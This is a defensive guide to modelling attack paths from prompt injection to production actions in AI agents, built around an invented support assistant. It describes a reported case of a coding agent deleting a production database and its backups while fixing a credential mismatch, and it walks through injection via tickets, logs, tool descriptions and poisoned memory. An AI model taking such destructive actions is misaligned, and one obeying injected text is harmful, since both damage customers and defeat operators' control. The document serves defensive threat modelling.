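# How to model attack paths from an injected prompt to an action in production

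## What an attack path is, and what a category label leaves out

An attack path is an ordered chain of steps from an entry point, where an attacker can put text that will reach an AI agent, to a production action, which changes a live system that customers depend on or discloses information from it. The chain usually joins two weaknesses that security people classify separately. Prompt injection concerns how the attacker's text comes to steer the agent, and excessive agency concerns how much the agent can then do.

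An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result, and then chooses the next action. It acts through tools, which are functions that do things like send an email or start a deployment. Each use of a tool is a tool call. The agent's context is all the text the model receives when choosing an action, regardless of who wrote it. It includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier tool calls, and any web page or message the agent has fetched.

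The example assistant is an invented system used by the support department of a software company. It reads customer tickets, looks up and edits customer records in the live database, answers by email, and can start a deployment when a fix is ready. Several of its tools therefore change production. Anyone with a free trial account can file a ticket, so strangers write part of the assistant's context.

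### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to September 2022, when Simon Willison coined it by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text himself. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker plants text in a web page, an email or a document and waits for the application to fetch it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) described the indirect form and demonstrated it against real products, including Bing's GPT-4 chat. A customer who manipulates the example assistant through a chat window injects directly, while one who writes a ticket that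 a support worker later asks the assistant to handle injects indirectly, without ever touching the assistant. With the indirect form, one poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

Organisations disagree about who counts as the attacker in a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only when the attacker is a third party, neither the user nor the AI. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, uses it more broadly, to cover input from both malicious actors and legitimate users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Two reviewers who both write "prompt injection" in a report may therefore have different people in mind.

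The injected text doesn't have to look like an attack, either. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world versions increasingly resemble social engineering rather than crude orders to ignore earlier instructions. Once the text is in the context, the attacker still has to hijack the agent, which means getting it to act on the attacker's instructions. Brodt and colleagues point out that models often refuse harmful requests, so the attacker may need further tricks. But injecting the text may be enough if it asks for something the model routinely does. The example assistant edits customer records as part of its job, so it has little reason to refuse a request to edit one.

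### Why the model has no enforced border

Parameterised queries fix SQL injection. The developer gives the database the command and the customer's text separately, and the database engine never interprets the text as a command. Developers might naturally hope for a similar fix for prompt injection.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. This is because a language model receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token, and nothing in that procedure distinguishes instructions from data. The post instead recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for it.

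The warning is based on how models work and is not a proof that a fix is impossible, but researchers describe the cause in much the same way. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) traces it to attention, the calculation through which tokens in the context influence one another, because every token goes through the same calculation whether it came from the user or from a retrieved document. Developers mark the difference with delimiters, role labels and written warnings, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls useful engineering practices but not a hard security boundary. The Decoder reported in December 2025 that OpenAI, which has a strong commercial reason to want a fix, has compared prompt injection to scams, which nobody has ever "fully 'solved'" either.

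Models may still partly distinguish instructions from user text. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared the internal states of a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, on 300 instruction texts and 300 user texts. A statistical measure of the distance between the two groups rose from about 0.61 at the input layer to about 0.91 at layer 8, then fell at each later layer measured. The preprint's interpretation is that the model partly separates the two groups, then loses the separation before the layers that shape its output. This is weak evidence about larger systems because the study tested only one small model, and some of the distance may reflect topic or style rather than who wrote the text.

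Training can make a model more likely to follow the designated instruction over others. *LLMON* (2026) presents a markup language that wraps each instruction and each piece of data in a typed, numbered block, with a separate call that designates which instruction to execute. After training on this markup, models executed the designated instruction more than 83% of the time on the project's own benchmark, which included competing instructions. This is an improvement, but it is a learned tendency, whereas a parameterised query always keeps data separate from commands. The benchmark's competing instructions are also only distractors, which are easier to resist than an attacker who keeps rewording an injection until it works.

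### Excessive agency

Excessive agency means more tools, permissions or freedom to act without approval than the agent's task needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces it to three root causes:

- Excessive functionality. An agent needs to read documents from a repository, and the tool its developer picked can also modify and delete them.
- Excessive permissions. A tool that should only read data connects to the database under an account that can also insert, update and delete.
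- Excessive autonomy. A tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

Each cause can be remedied separately. In OWASP's example, a personal assistant summarises incoming email using a mailbox tool that can also send messages. A malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could choose a tool that can't send, connect to the mail service with read-only access, or require the user to press "send" on every draft. Any one of these would stop the theft, even if the model didn't recognise the email as malicious.

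OWASP's definition does not require an attacker. It covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", and lists hallucination as a trigger alongside injection. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* describes a case from spring 2026, as told by Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software firm PocketOS. Without any injected prompt, a coding agent doing routine work in a test environment hit a credential mismatch, set out to fix it, and used an API token (a string that authorises requests to a service) to delete the firm's production database and the backups on the same storage volume. The infrastructure provider, Railway, later recovered the data and changed its interface so that deletions stay reversible for 48 hours. That change would help equally against an agent under an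 attacker's control.

Conversely, a user who talks a chatbot into claiming that 2+2 is 5 has carried out a prompt injection, but only that user sees the result. Kroll's *LLM Risks* (2024), from a security consultancy, says this is why people often rate injection as low-impact, and argues that the danger comes from chaining it with excessive agency.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for this kind of chain long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do what they aren't authorized to do themselves. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case. At Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, a compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file,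 which was in that same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It got some of its authority from its home directory and some from the user who ran it, and had no way to state which it was using for a given write. He proposed using capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and authorise access to it. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file, and the user had none for the billing file.

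Like the compiler, the example assistant takes in text from people who lack its authority, in this case the company's authority over customer records. Kroll describes a similar case, in which a model can open every user's documents and a line in its prompt tells it to fetch only the current user's. An injection that defeats that instruction lets anyone who asks use the model's access. Joint guidance on agentic AI from NCSC-NZ and five other government agencies also includes a confused-deputy scenario, according to TechInformed.

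Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, as Hardy did, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable". The practical rule is therefore to judge impact by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

### Two findings about the same system

Suppose two reviewers examine the example assistant. The first writes: "Prompt injection and excessive agency apply." The second writes a path statement with seven parts:

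1. Attacker: anyone who opens a free trial account.
2. Entry point: the body of a support ticket.
3. Hijack: a support worker asks the assistant to handle the ticket, and the assistant treats text in the body as instructions.
4. Tool call: the assistant uses its record-editing tool to change the contact address on another customer's account.
5. Agent identity (the account, token or cloud role under which a tool call runs): a service account that can write to every customer record.
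6. Affected resource: the contact-address field in the live customer database.
7. Effect: password-reset messages for that account now go to the attacker, who can take the account over.

The first finding is true, but it would also be true of many other systems. Kroll reported in 2024 that it had found a prompt injection vulnerability in 92% of its AI security assessments, although its clients are not a random sample. OWASP's separate Top 10 for agents does little to narrow the finding, because OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

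Both labels can also apply to a system that has no attack path. For example, the company could run the assistant in two separate modes. One reads tickets and has no tools, and the other edits records but reads only what senior staff have written. Injection can happen in the first mode and permissions are too broad in the second, but a stranger's ticket never reaches the editing tool. A finding that gives only the labels would be the same for this system as for the dangerous one.

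The path gives the company's engineers specific places to intervene to prevent the attack. If support staff never need the assistant to change contact addresses, the engineers can remove that function from the tool, and then no ticket can produce the edit, however it is worded. Removing the function is a cut, a control that makes a step impossible. They could instead limit each call to the record of the customer who filed the ticket, so that an attacker could change only his own address. A sterner warning in the assistant's instructions would affect only part 3, and would only make the hijack less likely. The first finding isn't enough to compare these options, because it includes no tool and no account.

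Detection also depends on the details of the attack path. Here, the sign of an attack is an edit to one customer's record while the assistant is handling another customer's ticket, perhaps followed soon after by a password reset. To notice it, the company has to log the ticket number and the edited account together. An engineer who knows only that "prompt injection applies" might reasonably start scanning tickets for suspicious phrases, and miss a ticket that reads like a polite request from a colleague.

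Parts 5 to 7 describe the impact. Each call exposes one account, the attacker can reach every account, and restoring the old address will not undo whatever the attacker read in the meantime. The two labels would apply equally well to an assistant that can only reorder the ticket queue.

A path statement is also useful because a reviewer can disprove it. If the service account turns out to be read-only, the path fails at part 5 and the reviewer can close the finding. It is hard to think of a discovery that would close a finding that gives only a category label.

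The seven parts extend a simpler model already in use. Lecture slides from UT Austin, which credit OpenAI for the framing, pair an untrusted source with a "dangerous sink" such as a shell or a cloud interface. The slides place a trust boundary between the two, a point where text or authority passes between parties trusted to different degrees. The seven-part version adds the identity and the effect, which the engineers above needed to choose a fix and judge the damage.

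Category lists are still useful for finding paths that a reviewer has missed. Each path describes one route, and a reviewer who has written five good ones can't be sure there isn't a sixth. Going through a list is a quick way to check. For example, the entry on supply chains can remind someone who has thought only about tickets to consider the third-party code behind the email tool. The lists also give developers, auditors and suppliers a shared vocabulary and point them to existing mitigations. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, OWASP's 2026 edition maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks in one appendix, and OWASP cautions that neither this list nor its list for agents covers the full picture alone.

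A sensible approach is to write the path and tag its parts with the categories, with prompt injection at part 3 and excessive agency at parts 4 and 5. The tags should include the edition's year because the numbering changes. Excessive agency was number 8 when Kroll wrote in 2024, number 6 in the 2025 list and number 3 in the 2026 list, where number 6 is now unbounded consumption.

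## Listing entry points, tools, identities and reachable production systems

A reviewer can't write a path statement like the one about the contact address without knowing what the assistant reads, which functions it can call and which accounts those calls run under. Reviewers who draw paths from memory tend to draw the ones they already had in mind. The inventory therefore comes first, as four lists:

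1. Everyone who can write text that will reach the agent's context.
2. Every tool, with the functions and arguments it really has.
3. The agent identity behind each tool call, with its effective permissions.
4. Everything those permissions reach indirectly, through pipelines, caches, secret stores and shared memory.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends a similar inventory, which records each agent's accountable owner, business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. That is enough to compare deployments, but an attack path starts with whoever writes the text the agent reads, and the inventory has no entry for them. The guide covers low-trust inputs elsewhere.

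### The example assistant in full

The example assistant reads public customer tickets, pages of the internal wiki and employees' messages in the company's chat, where support workers give it its tasks. It has tools for tickets, customer records and deployments, and it can also search the wiki and query the production logs. Its deployment tool starts a pipeline, the automated sequence that puts a version of the software on the live servers. The pipeline runs under one service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. That account can write to production and read the secret store, where the company keeps the passwords and keys for its other systems.

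A design document would describe the assistant in about this much detail. It's a reasonable place to start, but it records what someone intended when they wrote it. Design documents usually name services but not their individual functions. They rarely mention infrastructure that the agent shares with other programs, and nobody updates them when a supplier changes a tool.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies, includes a confused-deputy scenario that shows how a system description goes out of date. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and evaluates the permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output, and no document written at launch could have listed them. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the procurement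 agent's workflow and inherits all of that agent's privileges.

Each entry in the inventory needs a date and a piece of evidence, such as a configuration file, an access policy, a tool's schema or a log line. Where the design document and the running configuration differ, the reviewer should go by the configuration and report the difference.

### Who can write what the agent reads

Tickets are the obvious entry point. It helps to list every ticket field the assistant receives, including the title, attachment names and the customer's display name, because a filter on the body won't stop an injection in the title.

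Logs are also an entry point, because a web server records parts of whatever a visitor sends. They are easier to miss because engineers think of them as the company's own output. Researchers at the security firm Tenable used logs to attack Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google assistant that explains cloud logs. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could place a malicious prompt in the target organisation's log files by sending it a crafted request, and the assistant would read the prompt when a user asked about the logs. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the prompt could sit in the User-Agent header, the line in which a browser identifies itself. Google has since fixed the flaw. The example assistant also queries logs, so anyone who can load the company's website can write to the assistant's context, even without a trial account.

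Tool descriptions are another entry point. Whoever supplies a tool writes the text that explains to the model what the tool does, and the model typically receives this text before making any call. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, could hide instructions in its tool descriptions and quietly extract sensitive data. A description can also do harm without containing an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

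Some agents keep a memory of notes that they consult in later tasks. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) treats contaminated memory as a separate threat because the notes are planted before the task in which the agent acts on them. Chu describes a gap of weeks between the two, with nothing that looks abnormal at either end. Checking who has permission to write to the memory isn't enough. Often only the agent does, but if the memory is shared, anyone who can talk to the agent can in practice write to it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites an attack called MINJA, which poisons a shared memory through ordinary queries, without any permission to write to it. Chu reports that its injections succeeded 98.2% of the time.

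Messages from other agents need the same treatment. If a second agent summarises web pages and passes the summaries to the first, the author of a web page can write to the first agent's context, however well the company controls the channel between the agents. A source is only as trustworthy as the least trusted person who can influence what it passes on. This also applies to employees, who are trusted but paste text from customers into the company's chat.

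Published research is a poor guide to which entry points matter most. *A Survey on Agentic Security* found that 56.8% of evaluated attacks came through the user's query or the developer's standing instructions. It counted 24 papers on tool responses and only five on messages between agents. These figures reflect what researchers have studied, so fewer papers on an entry point doesn't mean it is safer.

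*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists five types of attacker, which can help in checking for missing writers: an unprivileged outsider, someone who controls content the agent might fetch, a supplier, an insider, and someone who has taken over an outside service the agent relies on. The person who controls the content may not be a user of the system, so a list of user accounts could miss them.

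The best way to list entry points is to record everything the model receives over a few dozen real tasks, trace each passage to its source, and look up who can edit that source. If it's unclear whether a field reaches the model, the reviewer can put a harmless, unique string in the field and search the model's recorded contexts for it.

### What each tool can really do

The inventory lists each of a tool's functions on its own line, because you can't tell much about a tool's risk from its name. OpenAI points out that approving a familiar service is not the same as approving every action it exposes, since searching tickets, changing records and sending external messages carry different risks.

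The reviewer should list the functions from the running system's schema, the machine-readable definition of each function's arguments and the values they accept. In the example assistant's design document, the deployment tool "deploys the approved fix". In the schema, the function takes the name of a service and of any version or branch in the company's repository, and nothing refers to approval. A call could therefore deploy a two-year-old version or an unreviewed branch to the live servers.

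A function's arguments need some thought. The function that answers tickets, for example, has no field for the recipient and always writes to the person who opened the ticket. This prevents the assistant from emailing arbitrary addresses, but not from emailing the attacker, who opened the ticket.

Schemas also change. OpenAI warns in its guide that a connector that is read-only today may gain a write action in an update. A company can store a copy of each schema and compare it with the live one before every release, so that a new function triggers a review before the agent can use it.

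### Whose authority each call uses

For every function, the reviewer needs the agent identity and its effective permissions, meaning everything its roles, group memberships and inherited rights allow, minus whatever the target system refuses. These permissions are often broader than anyone planned. The Australian Signals Directorate lists unintended role inheritance among the causes, and gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

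A call's permissions also depend on whether it runs under the requesting employee's own account or a shared one. The example assistant edits customer records under one service account, so a trainee's request carries as much authority as one from the head of support.

The entry should also record when permissions are checked. In one of the Directorate's scenarios, an agent much like the example assistant triages support tickets and retrieves account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component and grants it broad access at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on cached authorisation decisions and can still invoke account-management functions that should require a check on every request. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

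The inventory requires both cloud access policies and audit logs, because each is incomplete. Logs show only the permissions that someone has used, so an account that could delete the database but never has will look harmless. Policies include unused permissions, but a tool may be running under a different account from the one the reviewer looked up, which the logs will show. Management pages can also be incomplete. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), an account of an incident at the coding-tool maker Cline, mentions a page that showed no active tokens while an exposed token still worked.

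### What those permissions reach indirectly

An agent can have narrow permissions and still affect a system it has no access to, if it can influence another program that does have access. Finding these connections is a repetitive procedure:

1. List everything the agent's calls can read, write or start.
2. For each item, find out which other programs read it or run because of it, and under which accounts.
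3. Add everything those accounts can read, write or start. If this includes credentials, add the accounts that the credentials open.
4. Repeat from step 2 until a pass adds nothing new.

For the example assistant, the first pass finds a token that can only start the deployment pipeline. The second finds the pipeline's service account, which can write to production and read the secret store. The third finds the secret store's contents, including the password to the customer database. So even if the engineers removed address editing from the record tool, the pipeline could still reach the database that holds the addresses.

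These lists often omit caches. A build system keeps files from earlier runs to save time, and several jobs may restore files from the same cache. At Cline, an agent that read issue titles from any GitHub user had narrow permissions but shared a cache with the job that published releases. Rizwan identifies that shared cache as the route to the publishing credentials. Shared memory connects agents in a similar way, but it also belongs in the list of entry points because one agent's note ends up in another agent's context.

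*SoK* lists typical preconditions for each kind of attack surface, and a reviewer can check for several of them directly. Overly broad tokens let an attacker move from one cloud system to the next, writable memory lets a hijack persist, and an open message channel with weak authentication lets an attack spread from agent to agent.

The result is an upper limit on what an attacker could affect, because someone who can influence a program usually can't fully control it. For example, a stranger whose ticket leads the assistant to deploy an old version can't run new code under the service account, because that version is the company's own. A contractor who can add a branch to the repository might be able to run new code under that account.

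### The inventory as a table

Put together, the lists for the example assistant look like this:

| Input or function | Who can write the text it brings in | Identity and effective permissions | Indirect reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' chat | Employees, who also paste in customers' text | Chat account: read the support channels | None found |
| Search the wiki | All employees and contractors | Wiki account: read every page | None found |
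| Read a ticket | Anyone with a free trial account | Support account: read every ticket | None found |
| Answer a ticket by email | The email tool's supplier, through the tool description | Support account: write to whoever opened the ticket | The inbox of a possible attacker |
| Look up or edit a customer record | Customers, who fill in their own details | Service account: read and write every record | Password-reset messages, which go to the address on record |
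| Query the logs | Anyone who can send the website a request | Log account: read all production logs | None found |
| Start a deployment (service, version or branch) | Developers, whose messages appear in the build output | Token: start the pipeline | The pipeline's service account, and through it production, the secret store and the customer database |

Although the deployment function has the narrowest permission in the table, it has the widest reach. A reviewer who checked only the assistant's own token would have rated this function the safest of those that make changes.

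The assistant doesn't keep memory between tasks or exchange messages with other agents. The inventory should include both facts and the date someone checked them, because an upgrade could change either.

### The lethal trifecta

With the inventory done, two quick screens can tell the reviewer whether an agent deserves a full analysis. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed the older one, a warning against combining three capabilities in one agent:

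- "Access to your private data".
- "Exposure to untrusted content", which covers any mechanism that could bring an attacker's text or images to the model.
- "The ability to externally communicate" in a way that an attacker could use to steal the data.

According to Willison, an attacker can easily trick an agent into fetching private data and sending it out if the agent can read private data, read untrusted content and communicate externally. A tool that loads an image from a web address, or offers the user a link to click, can send out stolen information in the address. A single tool can provide all three capabilities. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read.

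The example assistant has all three parts of the trifecta. It can read every customer record, it reads tickets written by strangers, and it sends its answers to those strangers. A stranger could write a ticket that gets the assistant to look up another customer and include that customer's details in its reply.

Suppose the company responds by removing the function that answers tickets, so that a support worker writes every reply. The remaining functions can't send anything outside, so the assistant passes the screen. But a stranger can still file a ticket that describes a fault and presents an old version of the software as the fix. A support worker asks the assistant to handle the ticket, the assistant starts the deployment, and the pipeline's service account puts the old version on the live servers. Customers lose service or are exposed again to a security hole the company closed long ago.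 The trifecta doesn't cover this path because no private data has left, although this path may be the more damaging of the two.

Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft, and that agents with tools face other, "even nastier" risks.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, builds on the trifecta and on an older rule for programmers of the Chromium browser. As Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes it, the browser rule lets a piece of code have at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. Meta's version applies until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Until then, an agent must have "no more than two" of these properties "within a session":

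- Property A: it "can process untrustworthy inputs".
- Property B: it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data".
- Property C: it "can change state or communicate externally".

A session lasts until the agent restarts with a fresh context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent is not allowed to run autonomously and needs at least supervision through human approval or another reliable means of validation.

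Property A is the same as the trifecta's exposure to untrusted content, but B covers sensitive systems as well as private data, and C covers changing state as well as communicating. With these additions, Meta's rule covers the deployment path. Even without the function that answers tickets, the assistant reads strangers' text, has access to production and can change it, so the rule doesn't allow it to run on its own.

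The rule also differs from the trifecta in allowing an agent's properties to change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet without access to internal systems, then makes a one-way switch that gives it that access and removes its ability to communicate. The trifecta is only a warning about a combination and doesn't cover supervised use or switching.

Meta's rule also has a gap. An agent with A and C but not B passes, and Meta expects an injection there to have "no meaningful impact". Willison at first praised the rule for adding changes of state. In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, he objected that untrustworthy input combined with the ability to change state can produce harmful results even without access to anything private or sensitive. For example, a stranger could get an agent that reads public tickets and posts to the company's public status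 page to announce an outage that isn't happening, even though the agent holds no secrets. Counting the status page as a sensitive system would give the agent property B and close this gap, but "sensitive" would then mean whatever an attacker could do damage with, and the reviewer would have to work that out before applying the rule.

Meta also acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it. It says the rule supplements, but does not replace, least privilege (giving a program only the access it needs).

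Both screens can also give the wrong result if the inventory misses an entry point. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can access and change some production systems, so it has B and C. Its developers must keep A out by filtering everything that enters its context according to who wrote it. The software company might try this by moving deployments to a second assistant that reads only wiki pages and production logs, not tickets. The design document would list only B and C for that assistant, so it would pass. But anyone who can load the company's website can write to the logs, so the assistant has all three.

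## Building the path from both ends

The inventory lists what strangers can write to the example assistant and what the assistant can change, but not the order of events that leads from one to the other. A reviewer could start from a ticket and ask what might happen next, but the assistant can do so much with a ticket that the list soon becomes unmanageable. Starting from the damage has the opposite problem, because most ways of breaking a live server have nothing to do with the assistant. Working from both ends keeps the search small, since only the chains that meet are attack paths. The procedure has five steps:

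1. Write the harmful outcome as a goal that a test could confirm or refute.
2. Work backwards from the goal to the tool calls and agent identities that could bring it about.
3. Work forwards from each entry point to what the agent might do with the text.
4. Join two chains wherever the result of one step satisfies the conditions of the next.
5. Record each step with its precondition, mechanism, result and evidence.

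### Writing a goal that someone can test

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends that a team first decide what it is protecting and which actions the system should never take. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) also argues for starting from assets, now that AI is moving from standalone applications into agents that act through other software. A "never do" rule is easy to turn into an attacker's goal, which is to get the system to break the rule. The example assistant should never deploy a version of the software that no developer has approved.

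Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, warns that a vague goal such as "attacker compromises the agent" produces an analysis that is just as vague three levels down. Schneider recommends writing the goal as an evil user story, in the sentence format that product teams use to describe a feature. For the example assistant, the story could be, "As someone with a free trial account, I want my ticket to start a deployment, so that the company's customers run a version with a known security hole." Its three parts give the entry point, the goal, and the impact. Schneider considers an outcome usually a worry rather than a threat if nobody can think of a person who would want it.

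The persona in the story can also be an agent. Schneider has reviewers consider each agent twice, once as a rogue and once as a hijacking victim, and finds that teams tend to forget the second case.

An attack goal needs precise terms to be testable. In the goal "a public ticket causes an unauthorised deployment", a public ticket is one from a trial account, and a deployment is unauthorised if no developer has approved that version as the fix. The pipeline's records and the list of approvals are enough to check both. "Causes" is harder to check because the assistant might have deployed the same version anyway. To test this, a tester can run the task in a copy of the system with and without the suspicious passage in the ticket. The tester should repeat both runs several times because a model's output varies.

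### Working backwards from the deployment

Only an account with write access can change the live servers. The only such account within the assistant's reach is the pipeline's service account, which acts only when someone starts the pipeline. Developers can start it from their own accounts, and the assistant can start it with its token. The assistant's deployment function accepts any version in the repository, so the last event in the attack path before the pipeline starts is a call to that function with the name of an unapproved version.

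The assistant could decide to make this deployment call on its own after reading something in its context, or a support worker could tell it to deploy that version, perhaps because the assistant has just recommended it. A reviewer who thinks only about hijacked agents will probably miss the second case, in which the worker gives the order in good faith.

The backward search also turns up routes that don't involve the assistant. For example, a persuasive ticket might get a developer to deploy an old version by hand. Changing the assistant's tools wouldn't prevent that, but it is worth reporting to whoever handles social engineering.

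### Working forwards from the ticket

Working forwards, the reviewer follows the ticket's text to every place it could end up. Usually a support worker asks the assistant to handle the ticket, and the assistant reads it directly. A support worker might also paste the text into the company's chat. Or an employee might copy the customer's suggested workaround into the wiki, where the assistant finds it weeks later while working on someone else's ticket. Each of these paths puts the attacker's text into the context of a task in which the assistant can also start deployments.

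Schneider suggests asking at each step what could go wrong, which controls would prevent it, and what happens if those controls fail. Schneider also advises teams to understand the whole path before proposing fixes. This is sensible, because a team that starts by discussing a filter for tickets may never examine the wiki.

### Joining the chains

The forward chains end with the attacker's text in the context, and the backward chains begin with a request to deploy a particular version. They join if the text can lead the assistant to make or recommend that request. This step is the hijack, the only one the reviewer can't establish from configuration files.

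The reviewer also has to compare the details of two chains before joining them. For example, running the attacker's own code on the live servers requires a branch that contains the code, and a stranger with a trial account can't add one, so those chains can't be joined. The reviewer should keep the incomplete chain and note the missing condition, because a later change, such as accepting code from the public, could supply it.

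The most direct path for the deployment goal looks like this:

| Step | Precondition | Mechanism | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File a ticket | The attacker has a free trial account | The form accepts any text | The text is in the ticket queue | A test ticket |
| Reach the context | A support worker asks the assistant to handle the ticket | The ticket function returns the whole body | The text is in a context with access to the deployment function | The recorded context of a real task |
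| Hijack | The ticket names an old version that still exists | The assistant accepts the old version as the fix | The assistant decides to deploy it | None yet |
| Call the tool | The assistant's token is valid | The function accepts any version | The pipeline receives a request to start | The function's schema |
| Change production | The pipeline requires no human approval | The service account installs the version | Customers are using the old version | The pipeline's configuration and access policy |

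Each row's result should supply what the next row needs. If it doesn't, either a step is missing or the path doesn't work. The evidence column also helps keep reviewers from mistaking a plausible path for a finding. Here, four of the five steps have evidence but the hijack is assumed, so the reviewer knows to test it.

### Attack trees

A table works for one path, but this goal has several. An attack tree shows them together, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it below. The attacker needs every item under an AND node, but only one under an OR node.

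Schneider gives a simplified example in which the attacker wants to steal a developer's credentials in order to deploy code with a backdoor. Four conditions sit under an AND node:

- The developer installs a malicious MCP server that looks harmless.
- Malicious instructions reach the agent.
- The server has access to stored credentials.
- The agent can connect to the attacker's systems.

The second condition is an OR node, because the instructions could arrive in a tool's description or through a legitimate tool that changes after approval. The second alternative appears to describe an attack in which no server was malicious when the developer installed it. A strict reading of the tree excludes that attack, because the AND node always requires a malicious installation. Labelling the nodes makes this mistake easier to find than it would be in a written description.

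The tree for the example assistant has an AND node at the top and two OR nodes below it:

- Goal: a public ticket causes an unauthorised deployment. AND:
  - The attacker can identify an old version that still exists.
  - The ticket's text reaches the assistant's context. OR:
    - A support worker asks the assistant to handle the ticket.
    - A support worker pastes the text into the chat.
    - An employee copies the text into the wiki, and the assistant finds it in a later search.
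  - The assistant requests the deployment. OR:
    - It decides to deploy the version by itself.
    - It recommends the version, AND a support worker tells it to go ahead.
  - The deployment function accepts the unapproved version.
  - The pipeline starts on the assistant's token without human approval.
  - The pipeline's service account installs the version on the live servers.

The text can arrive in three ways and the request can come about in two, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 paths. All six end with the same three steps: the function accepts the version, the pipeline starts, and the service account installs it. Blocking any one of these steps for unapproved versions would make the goal unreachable. Stopping employees from pasting customers' text into the chat would still leave four paths. Requiring a support worker to confirm each deployment would prevent the assistant from deploying by itself,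 but would leave the three paths in which it persuades the worker.

The chat and wiki branches also share the step where an employee copies the customer's text. The copy appears under the employee's name, so a control that relies on the recorded author would treat it as trusted.

A plain AND node doesn't specify the order of its items. The order is fairly obvious here, but where it isn't, the reviewer should number the items, because a control that takes effect after the deployment can't prevent it.

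According to Schneider, a 2024 study by Broccia and colleagues found that users understood attack-defence trees, which also include the defender's countermeasures, and considered them useful. That is a reason to use trees in meetings, but it doesn't establish that trees help teams find more attack paths.

### When to use a graph

Each item in a tree has one parent, so a step that belongs to several branches has to appear several times. The assistant's tree avoids this by putting the shared steps directly under the goal. Repetition is harder to avoid when the reviewer adds a second goal. A ticket that changes another customer's contact address reaches the context by the same three routes as a ticket that starts a deployment, so a second tree would have to repeat all three. If someone later closes one of those routes, the reviewer has to remember to update both trees.

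In a graph, each step appears once, with arrows to every step it makes possible. A graph can also contain loops. Suppose the company doesn't publish its version numbers. An attacker could file a ticket asking which version fixed a certain fault, and the assistant might answer by email. The attacker could then file a second ticket that names the version. The result of the first ticket is a precondition of the second, so the attacker goes through the ticket function twice. A tree can only show this by drawing the ticket function again.

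But a graph of a whole system quickly becomes hard to read. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full record as a graph and draw a tree for whichever goal people need to discuss.

### STRIDE applied to the components

Many companies already have a threat-modelling method, often STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s. It is named after its six threat types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Reviewers commonly check each component of a system against all six.

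Schneider does this for an enterprise email assistant. The mailbox authenticates its users, the retrieval system filters documents, only authorised people can change the model's instructions, and the tools check permissions. Every component passes, but an attack like EchoLeak, which extracted company data from Microsoft's Copilot, could still go through all of them, because the harm comes from combining components that each behave as designed. Microsoft reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries.

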